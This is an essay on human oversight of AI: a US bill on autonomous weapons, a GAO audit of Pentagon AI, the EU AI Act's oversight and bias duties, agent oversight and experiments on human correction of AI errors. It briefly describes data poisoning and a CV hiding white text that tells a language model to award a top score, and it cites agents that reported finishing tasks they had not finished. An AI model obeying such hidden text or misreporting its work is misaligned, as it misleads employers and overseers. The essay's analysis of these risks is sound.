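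The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 4697, is a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets. For these it would require:

- a designated commander who is accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much the AI contributed;
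- limits on time, area and targets that the system cannot widen without human authorisation;
- records of the target data, the decision logic and what the operators did, detailed enough for a later review;
- technology that cleared personnel can audit, and that is explainable to them "to the greatest extent possible";
- a design that keeps an unmanned platform from choosing new targets if it loses contact with its operators;
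- continuous monitoring for changes that call for new tests or a new legal review;
- approval by senior officials before development and before fielding, with some exceptions.

Much of this resembles Directive 3000.09, but a Secretary of Defense could not rewrite a statute as he or she can a directive. The bill also refers to the five principles as they stood on 1 January 2025, so weapons would have to meet that version even if the department later weakened the principles.

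The bill would not require a person to approve every strike, since the commander may answer for a whole class of them. It also defines the commander oddly, as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command who has authority over the weapon. This could be a general far from the fighting, who would still have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". The definition makes it clear whom to blame, but it does less to ensure that anyone examines a target closely.

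The bill went to the Senate's Armed Services Committee. In July the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported progress on military AI rules in the Senate, while Wilbanks and Chappell's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) found that important gaps in civilian protection remained. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still urging Congress to add safeguards to the annual defence authorisation act.

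There is more agreement on the general idea of human oversight than this slow progress suggests. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked Congress to keep final decisions about lethal force with humans, shortly after Vice President Vance had said that people, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions. The remaining dispute is mainly over whether the law should require the military to follow this principle.

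### What GAO found in ten projects

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-107837), published on 14 October 2026, examines how the department applies its own guidance. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy, Special Operations Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which is software that carries out tasks by itself. The department had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and GAO warned that the ten in its survey cannot represent them all.

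GAO compared the projects with six "tenets", which a 2021 memo set out to put the five principles into practice. They cover governance, the trust of the soldiers who use AI, the product life cycle, requirements, cooperation with others and the workforce. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets are not rules, although people who build AI at the Pentagon understand them to be important. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives most of the results:

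| Subject | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Project requirements | Four said that none of them matched the tenets |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Oversight bodies in guidance | Nine had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities in guidance | Seven had taken steps |

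The projects did best on governance and worse on requirements and monitoring. The weakness in requirements is probably more serious, because developers build and test what the requirements specify. Some projects were at an early stage, which may explain why an official didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system. But the principle of reliability calls for testing across the entire life cycle, and monitoring is harder to add once a system is in use. The survey measured how closely projects followed guidance, and does not show that anyone used a system unlawfully.

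The survey took place between June and August 2025, months before Hegseth's strategy, so the strategy can't explain these answers. According to Bot Mutiny, officials gave practical reasons. The Marine Corps said that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force said that companies' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms. Officials also wanted more access to people who knew the guidance.

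Such people were scarce. The division responsible for the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 and did not expect to fill the rest while it was being reorganised. The council where the services were meant to compare problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because of other priorities. Officials from four parts of the department said collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that period. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished. The Pentagon's chief technology officer claimed that the number of staff using commercial AI tools through the department's platform had grown from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June.

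The Air Force's answer bears directly on explainability, because the department can't give operators an explanation of a model if it doesn't have one. In 2026 the department bargained hard to free itself from companies' usage policies, but to meet its own directive it also needs access to the companies' data and test results.

GAO recommended that the council get a charter and that the department deal with the staff shortage. The department agreed to both, but NPR found that it had done neither by 22 October. Hegseth had argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". This may be true of some office software, but the argument is weaker for target recognition, where an error can cause an unlawful killing as well as a military failure.

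### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, one of which is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. In 2023 they instructed an expert group to draft elements of an agreement, leaving open whether it would be binding, and to report to a review conference scheduled for November 2026. A 2025 draft combined the rival terms "judgement" and "control" in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

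The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Some supporters of a treaty have therefore turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough but resolutions aren't binding. In November 2025 more than 150 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in a General Assembly committee, and the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it. The UN Secretary-General had called for a binding treaty by 2026. At the end of that year no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force, and the general law of war continued to govern their use.

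## The EU AI Act: oversight as a legal duty

The AI Act legally requires human oversight, information for users and checks for bias for many civilian uses of AI. Authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching most of these duties. The duties were originally due to start in August 2026 but will now start in December 2027 at the earliest. The Act does not cover systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

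Most of the seven requirements in the 2019 guidelines have a counterpart in the Act. Human oversight became Article 14, robustness Article 15 and data governance Article 10, while transparency is mainly in Article 13. Legislators put the rules on bias under several headings rather than giving fairness its own article. They left societal and environmental well-being mostly to voluntary codes of conduct.

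The guidelines were meant for all AI, but these articles apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives credit scoring, exam scoring and CV-sorting software as examples. Other systems are high-risk because they are regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, or safety components of them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The Commission's guidance on which systems are high-risk was still a draft in August 2026, according to the lawyer Kowalski (2026).

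### What the provider must tell the deployer

Article 13 requires the provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use that include the system's purpose, its measured accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, the oversight measures, and any changes the provider has already planned. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, contains the full list.

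Some of the most useful items are conditional. The provider must describe the system's technical ability to explain its output "where applicable", and its performance for particular groups of people "when appropriate". A provider whose tool cannot explain its scores might argue that it has nothing to describe, but the deployer must still be able to interpret those scores. The provider of a hiring tool probably has no good reason to leave out the tool's performance for different groups.

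All the information required by Article 13 goes to the deployer. The 2020 self-assessment list similarly covered explanations only to users. A rejected job applicant gets no information under Article 13 and has to rely on Article 86, which applies only after a decision.

### What an overseer must be able to do

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Oversight must be proportionate to those risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

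*Article 14*, in the official text on the European Commission's AI Act website, lists five abilities that the provider must give overseers, as appropriate and proportionate. The following examples show what these could mean for a tool that scores job applicants from 0 to 100.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Example for a recruiter |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that the tool reads foreign diplomas badly, and she can see when it suddenly rejects twice as many people |
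| Remain aware of automation bias | Her training includes cases in which the tool was confidently wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 62 is not a 62% chance of doing well in the job |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can invite someone with a low score, or undo a rejection |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She can halt the screening without automatically rejecting everyone still in the queue |

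Article 14 specifies what the overseer must be able to do, and a provider can comply even if the overseer never does it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns the article into practical checks, such as whether an operator can take control at any time and whether the system records its actions. These checks are worth doing, but a hiring tool could pass them all even if no recruiter at the company using it had overridden a score in two years.

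Article 14 mentions automation bias and, as far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find the choice somewhat arbitrary, since overseers are prone to other biases, including an aversion to algorithms. They also see a mismatch in requiring the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias when it occurs at the deployer's workplace. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but it can't stop an employer from giving one recruiter 400 applications a day.

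Awareness is also a modest goal, because a recruiter can know about automation bias and still follow the score. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the duty will be hard to enforce. To prove that automation bias distorted a decision, an authority would often need to know the right decision, which nobody can establish in many cases. They propose that technical standards refer to the latest research on the bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

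Article 14 has one stricter rule, for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a station's cameras with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate verification matters a lot. If each reviewer would accept a false match 20% of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would accept it only 4% of the time. But if both look at the same blurred picture and know that the software found a match, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the figure could be close to 20%.

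The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border guards are among the most likely users of this software, so the rule may protect fewer people than it appears to.

### How Article 14 differs from GDPR Article 22

A company can comply with Article 14 and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR, or the reverse, because Article 14 is about whether people can supervise a system and Article 22 is about whether a person takes a real part in each decision.

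Suppose an employer lets its hiring tool send rejections automatically. A trained recruiter watches the overall results, reads a sample of the files and can stop the tool at any moment. This arrangement could well be effective oversight under Article 14. But each rejection is still a solely automated decision, so under the GDPR the employer needs one of the permitted grounds, and a rejected applicant can usually demand that a human look at the case.

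If the recruiter instead reads every application carefully and treats the score as one factor among several, Article 22 probably doesn't apply. But the tool still breaches Article 14 if the provider never told her how accurate it is or what the score means.

The two articles also help catch different errors. Someone who reads a single file may notice that the tool misread a diploma, but will rarely notice a pattern across many files. An employer that wants to catch both needs both kinds of human involvement, and the GDPR's rules on this are already law.

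### Accuracy, robustness and bias

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks, and to perform consistently throughout their life cycle. The provider must declare the system's accuracy levels in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum figure, but it directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Requiring consistent performance effectively covers drift, although the article does not use that term.

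Robustness in Article 15 means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. A provider might achieve this with a backup system or a plan for failing safely. Cybersecurity includes protection against data poisoning, in which an attacker adds manipulated examples to the training data, and against inputs designed to mislead a model. For instance, a job applicant might add white text on a white background to a CV, instructing a language model to give it a top score.

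The article's only explicit rule on bias covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. Providers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any loops that remain.

For example, suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs, and a hiring tool shortlists 300 of the men and 240 of the women. The tool is then trained on its own shortlist as examples of good applicants. Men make up 56% of those examples, although they were only half of the qualified applicants. Even without an attack on the system or a component failure, the tool may favour men more strongly in the next round, and the round after that would then start from an even more uneven shortlist.

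Most of the other rules on bias are in Article 10, under data governance. The provider must examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. It must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and reflect the place and setting where people will use the system. A hiring tool trained on applications in Madrid may therefore need other data before a company in Helsinki can use it.

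The Act places only a small part of bias control under robustness, namely feedback loops in systems that keep learning. This makes sense because such a system can get worse over time without anyone changing it. But the boundary isn't sharp, because the same loop can develop more slowly if a provider sells a fixed model and trains a new version every year on its customers' hiring decisions. The rule in Article 15 might not apply, since the model doesn't learn while in use. Article 10 would, because its duty to examine data specifically mentions outputs that influence later inputs.

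Article 72, on post-market monitoring, covers bias that appears after the sale. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use it to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 9, on risk management, the provider must also use this data to evaluate new risks, which should include risks of discrimination. Neither article expressly requires anyone to keep comparing rejection rates between groups, so a provider could monitor only overall accuracy and claim to comply. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027, and this would be a good place to close the gap.

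### Sensitive data for finding bias

A company can't easily tell whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic or religious minority unless it knows who belongs to one. The GDPR generally prohibits the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health, sexual orientation and some other subjects. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who needed such data to detect and correct bias.

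*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The exception applies only when its use is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. Anyone using the exception must also restrict access to the data, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

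Another condition bars other parties from receiving or accessing the data. This protects applicants but makes testing harder, because the employer deals with the applicants while the expertise lies with the provider. An employer that collects ethnic data for a bias test can't send it to the provider, but the provider could write a test for the employer to run, much as journalists sent Amsterdam their tests to run on the city's data.

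Article 4a allows employers to look for bias but does not require them to. Employers also do not need to rely on it for every comparison. Sex and age are not among the GDPR's special categories, so an employer can usually compare results for men and women under the ordinary rules. Article 4a already applies because legislators wanted providers to be able to prepare for the later duties.

### One hiring tool, from provider to applicant

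The duties are easier to follow through one invented case. A software company sells its scoring tool to a private employer that runs warehouses. A woman applies for a job after five years at home with her children, gets a low score and receives a rejection. Once the high-risk rules apply to the tool, the main duties will be these:

| Stage | Who is responsible | Main duties | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
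| Development | Software company | Examine the data for bias, test the tool and design it for oversight | 9, 10, 14, 15 |
| Sale | Software company | Assess the tool's compliance, register it in an EU database and supply instructions | 13, 43, 49 |
| Before use | Employer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | 26 |
| Screening | Employer | Follow the instructions, monitor the tool, use relevant and representative input data where it controls them, keep logs for at least six months, and tell applicants about the tool | 26 |
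| Rejection | Employer | Explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision, if the applicant asks | 86 |
| After a problem | Both | The employer reports the risk and suspends use; the software company corrects, disables, withdraws or recalls the tool | 20, 26 |

If a hiring tool marks people down for gaps in employment, the software company should be the first to discover, through its examination under Article 10, that this affects women more often than men. No outside body has to check this examination, because providers of hiring tools assess their own compliance.

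The employer's recruiter is the next safeguard. She may know that a gap in employment hardly matters for warehouse work, and she must have the authority to override the score. If she overrides it often for the same reason, the employer should tell the software company, which otherwise might never hear about the problem.

Article 27 requires some organizations to assess in advance how an AI system could affect fundamental rights. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A city that uses an AI tool to hire office staff would therefore have to consider who the tool might harm and how they could complain, but an ordinary private employer, such as a warehouse company, would not.

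An employer can also take on the provider's duties without meaning to. If it uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs, it may turn a system that wasn't high-risk into one that is, in which case Article 25 treats the employer as the provider. The chatbot's developer must then help with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers may not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. An employer that ignored such a clause would still have to meet the provider's duties, but without a right to that help.

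### The applicant's right to an explanation

According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal effects or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

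The GDPR's right to learn the logic of a decision applies only to solely automated decisions, as the Court of Justice has interpreted that term. The right in Article 86 of the AI Act is wider in this respect. It covers any decision the deployer takes on the basis of the system's output, so an employer can't avoid it by having a recruiter read every file.

Article 86 is narrower in other respects. It covers only the uses listed in Annex III, so it does not cover, for example, an AI medical device that is high-risk only as a product. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* notes that it also excludes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity. Other laws can restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide it. AlgoSoc therefore argues that its practical effect may be limited,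 because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right. This is a fair prediction for fully automated rejections, but AlgoSoc underrates the value of Article 86 for the many decisions in which a person takes part.

The wording also leaves room for poor explanations. The employer could write that the tool scored her application and a recruiter made the final decision, which describes the tool's role but leaves out the gap in her CV. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. By that standard, the "main elements" would have to include the factors that counted most. The Court of Justice read the GDPR's right to an explanation in much the same way, so BEUC's reading has a good chance of prevailing.

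Article 86 doesn't entitle the woman to a new decision, but she can complain to the authority that supervises AI systems or use the explanation in a discrimination claim. An equality body, like the ombudsman in the Finnish loan case, could also help her. Under the amended Article 77, such bodies can get the documentation they need through the supervising authority, which must obtain it from the company where necessary.

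### Agents that act faster than people can review

Article 14 applies to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in many steps, only when they are high-risk. An agent that searches for job candidates, scores them and rejects them is high-risk, while one that books meetings normally isn't. The 2026 amendment mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technologies that helps define which systems an assessment body is competent to examine. The amendment contains no special rules on how people should oversee agents.

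*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every action to a reviewer would satisfy the letter of Article 14 but defeat its purpose. Suppose a recruiting agent decides on 600 applications an hour, and a recruiter needs three minutes to review one properly. She can check 20 an hour, or one in 30. If the agent had to wait for her approval each time, it would lose nearly all of its speed, and she would be under pressure to approve decisions unread.

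*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that Article 14 assumes people can follow what a system does in real time and can halt or reverse its actions. Neither is certain with an agent that takes hundreds of small steps, some of which, like sending an email, cannot be undone. An overseer also can't simply rely on the agent's own reports. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites cases in which agents reported completing tasks that they had not completed.

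Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose to do more of the oversight in advance. It has three phases:

1. Before the agent starts, the person responsible specifies what the paper calls a normative agenda. This is a structured set of rules, limits and values, together with the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter to a human.
2. The agent plans and acts within the agenda, and a human steps in when one of those conditions is met.
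3. Afterwards, the person inspects the logs and the agent's justifications, and revises the agenda for the next round.

The agenda might forbid the recruiting agent from counting employment gaps against anyone. It might also require the agent to forward every application that mentions a disability, and to pause if rejection rates for men and women differ too much.

Baum and colleagues base part of their argument on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's work on automation. In his account, a supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result. Monitoring is the hardest to keep up, because attention drifts and people get used to anomalies. Baum and colleagues conclude that as machines become more autonomous, human effort is better spent before and after they act.

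They also argue that step-by-step review can miss the larger purpose. A self-driving car can brake and merge correctly every time and still ignore the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. Similarly, each of the recruiting agent's rejections might look defensible, while together they exclude nearly everyone over fifty. An employer that wanted a mixed workforce would have to tell the agent beforehand, because an agent doesn't pick up a company's values over years of working there, as an employee might.

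Under this proposal, the person who sets the agenda must answer for what the agent does, even if they were not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. This is a moral claim, not a rule of the AI Act, but it would at least stop an employer from blaming the software for rejecting an applicant.

Planned oversight is limited because people can plan only for problems they foresee. The agent may also misread a rule or follow it in a way nobody intended. An employer with fifty carefully written rules may feel in control while the agent deals with a case that none of them covers. Baum and colleagues discuss the risk of this illusion of control, and they want planned oversight to complement live intervention, not replace it.

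Article 14 requires the same combination of planned and live oversight. Much of the oversight can be planned in advance, because the article lets oversight vary with the system's autonomy and doesn't require a person to approve every action. But rules written in advance are not enough, because people must also be able to oversee the system while it is in use, override its outputs and stop it.

A fast agent can therefore probably comply if its important actions are delayed or reversible. The recruiting agent could hold its rejections for two days, which would do applicants little harm. In that time, the recruiter could read a sample, compare results across groups and cancel a whole batch if something looked wrong. Actions that are both harmful and irreversible would need approval beforehand, or the agent shouldn't be able to take them.

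### The new dates and the late standards

The amendment was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. The high-risk requirements for the uses in Annex III, including hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The old date still appears often because, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains, 2 August 2026 remains the Act's general start date and only specific provisions have moved.

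The right to an explanation probably has no practical effect until December 2027, but the amended text does not settle the question. Before the amendment, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave the right's start date as 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed Articles 6 to 27, apart from a provision on guidelines, but not Article 86, so on a literal reading people can already demand explanations. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which makes the uses in Annex III high-risk, doesn't apply yet.

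Older systems may remain outside the rules for much longer. If a provider puts a hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but those for private employers have no such deadline. Someone rejected by a private employer using an unchanged tool in 2031 might still have to rely on the GDPR and equality law.

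Legislators gave two main reasons for the delay. The Act's technical standards, called harmonised standards, were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce it. The Commission had requested the standards in May 2023. The one most relevant to oversight, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and was still a draft when *AI Agents Under EU Law* discussed it in April 2026. Some authorities have meanwhile written their own guidance, such as the *Human oversight guideline* from Spain's AI agency, AESIA. But a company that follows such guidance is not presumed to comply with the Act, as it would be if it followed a harmonised standard.

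There is a good case for waiting for standards. Without them, companies must guess what "appropriate" accuracy means, and authorities in different countries may disagree with their guesses. A company could spend heavily on a compliance system and then have to rebuild it. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the extra time.

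The Commission had wanted to link the start of the duties to whether the supporting measures were ready. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final text set fixed dates instead. Companies can plan for a fixed date, and slow work on standards can't postpone it indefinitely. But if the standards are late again, companies will face the same problem in 2027 that justified the delay in 2026.

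Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment from the view that the Act demands too much. She calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained time, since if the duties are too heavy now, they will be just as heavy in December 2027.

The opposite criticism is that the delay harms the people the Act was supposed to protect. Legislators said they did not want to reduce protection, but the Commission, in its overview of the Act, calls existing law insufficient for the challenges AI may bring. For at least 16 more months, employers can use hiring tools without the Act's safeguards. The exception for older systems also gives providers a reason to sell early and change little, which could discourage them from fixing a biased design.

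The shortage of standards is a much better reason to postpone technical duties than to postpone disclosure and human oversight. A provider may well need a standard to know how to measure robustness, but an employer can tell applicants that it uses a scoring tool, or give a trained recruiter the authority to overrule the tool, without one. Legislators could have postponed only the technical duties and let the others start in August 2026.

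## Experiments on whether human overseers correct AI errors

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to make oversight possible, but a recruiter who can override a score may still fail to override a wrong one. Oversight protects people only if the overseer notices that an output is wrong, can make a better judgment in that case, and has the authority and time to change it. She must also leave most correct outputs unchanged.

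Leaving correct outputs alone gets more important as the system gets more accurate. Take yes-or-no decisions, and let e be the share the system gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the overseer corrects, and o the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. She improves accuracy only if

e × c > (1 − e) × o.

Suppose a system decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 100 wrong. An overseer who corrects half of the errors fixes 50, but if she also overturns 10% of the 900 correct decisions, she adds 90. If the system gets 10 wrong and she again corrects half, she increases the total number of errors if she overturns more than 5 of the 990 correct decisions.

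The calculation also requires a known right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether an employer's overseer would have to adopt the provider's interpretation of fairness in hiring. If not, the overseer and the provider could disagree about whether a shortlist contains an error. Many experiments avoid this problem by using tasks with a known answer, so their results are more informative about accuracy than about fairness.

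### Lending and hiring professionals in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals resist discriminatory advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the 2023 experiment, which began with 528 people from the general population acting as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and played a game in which they received money and chose how much to pay back, as a stand-in for repaying a loan.

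The researchers trained AI models on the results. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked without AI, a third with a fair model and a third with a generic one. The researchers told the last group that the model took gender and nationality into account, and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen showed a grade for each characteristic, so a professional could see when an applicant had lost points for being a woman.

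The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. They favoured women over men without AI, showed no such preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants, while the fair AI did not reduce bias based on nationality.

Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals were averse to algorithms rather than prone to automation bias. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. An overseer can therefore disregard a system much of the time and still let its bias affect the results. The professionals' own preferences about gender and nationality also influenced their choices as much with AI as without it.

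The result is harder to interpret because the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant performed, and the generic models predicted performance better than the fair ones (91% accuracy against 85% in hiring). Someone who overrode the generic AI to be fair could therefore expect to lose money. But real recruiters face similar pressure. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted better guidance on when to override the AI.

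Human involvement may still have reduced the discrimination. The generic AI strongly favoured men, but the professionals followed it only loosely, so it would probably have discriminated more if it had decided alone. The professionals also followed the fair AI only loosely, which weakened its effect.

The Commission's summary, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), calls for moving from individual oversight to an integrated system that addresses both human and AI biases. It recommends monitoring outcomes continuously and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, feedback that the professionals had complained they did not get.

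### Following advice selectively

Some people accept advice mainly when it fits what they already believe. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, whose research Gaudeul and colleagues cite, asked participants in the Netherlands to judge teachers with the help of a prediction that contradicted other evidence. They found no sign of automation bias, as participants did not follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. But participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, with no significant difference between predictions from an algorithm and those from an expert.

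When the researchers repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, they did not find this selective pattern. They suggested that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination. That awareness may fade as people forget the scandal. In a related experiment, 124 police officers showed no automation bias either, but they probably had confirmation bias, a tendency to trust advice that matched their own view.

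Selective reliance is harder to detect than automation bias. Recruiters who overrule an AI in a third of cases are evidently not just clicking "approve", but if they mostly overrule it when it recommends a woman, their oversight is making hiring less fair. The employer will discover this only if it compares overrides across groups.

### What the pooled experiments found

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

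The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average performances divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A positive value means people and AI together did better than the alternative.

| Human and AI together, compared with | Tasks included | g |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | All | 0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | All | −0.23 |
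| The better of the two alone | Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two alone | Creating something, such as a text or image | 0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| The better of the two alone | Those where people alone beat the AI | 0.46 |
| The better of the two alone | Those where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

In one task from the same set of experiments, detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%. Together they reached 69%, so people introduced more errors than they corrected. In another task, identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

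This is a problem for the ethics frameworks, since organisations often buy a system because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to correct it. In the experiments, people did better with AI than alone, which is a good reason for a welfare office to give its caseworkers an accurate tool. But the improvement comes from the tool, so it is little evidence that the caseworkers catch its mistakes.

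Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in October 2026 that covers only generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they used AI agents to find and read the studies, and the agents extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experimenters tested the AI by itself. It is lower than the −0.23 found in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so it is not good evidence of a decline.

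Human-AI teams did better in experiments where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, whether they were compared with people alone or with the better of the two working alone. This is a reason to give the overseer a separate task, such as phoning an applicant about an unclear document, rather than have her repeat the AI's work. However, these experiments may also have differed from the rest in other ways, and the authors do not claim that dividing the work caused the improvement.

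Neither meta-analysis tested oversight directly. The researchers pooled accuracy with other measures of performance, such as quality or speed, and many participants were online crowdworkers with no training for the task. In the 2026 analysis, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, so trained professionals might also be better overseers.

### Whether explanations help the overseer

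Many experts hold the plausible opinion that explanations make oversight work, but experiments support it only in part. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability* (2025) reports that 77% of a panel of 30 experts rejected the idea that effective oversight reduces the need for explainability. Several warned that an overseer who doesn't know how a system reached its conclusion can only rubber-stamp it.

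In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 results, however, people gained more from working with an AI, compared with working alone, when it provided explanations. One possible reason is that generative AI can provide explanations in ordinary language.

But if people assisted by an AI are more accurate than people working alone, that doesn't prove they detected more of its errors. Suppose a caseworker is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%. If fluent explanations persuade her to follow the AI every time, her accuracy rises to 90%, but she catches none of its mistakes.

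*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews studies in which explanations raised people's trust in recommendations even when the recommendations were wrong. In one study, this happened even though the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked. In another, people who could see how a model worked became worse at finding and correcting its errors. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, published in The Parliament Magazine, reports an experiment in which participants received an explanation of an algorithm and used the algorithm over several rounds, but did not learn to disregard its poor advice.

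An explanation is probably most useful to overseers when they can check it against something else. If the system refuses a loan because of three missed payments, they can look at the bank statements. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals saw that the AI gave a high income two plus signs, but they could not independently check whether income deserved so much weight. They could also see that the AI marked down women, which they could challenge without outside evidence if they had a reason to object.

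The same explanation may therefore be more useful to the applicant than to the loan officer. The applicant knows whether he missed the payments and has a strong motive to point out any mistake.

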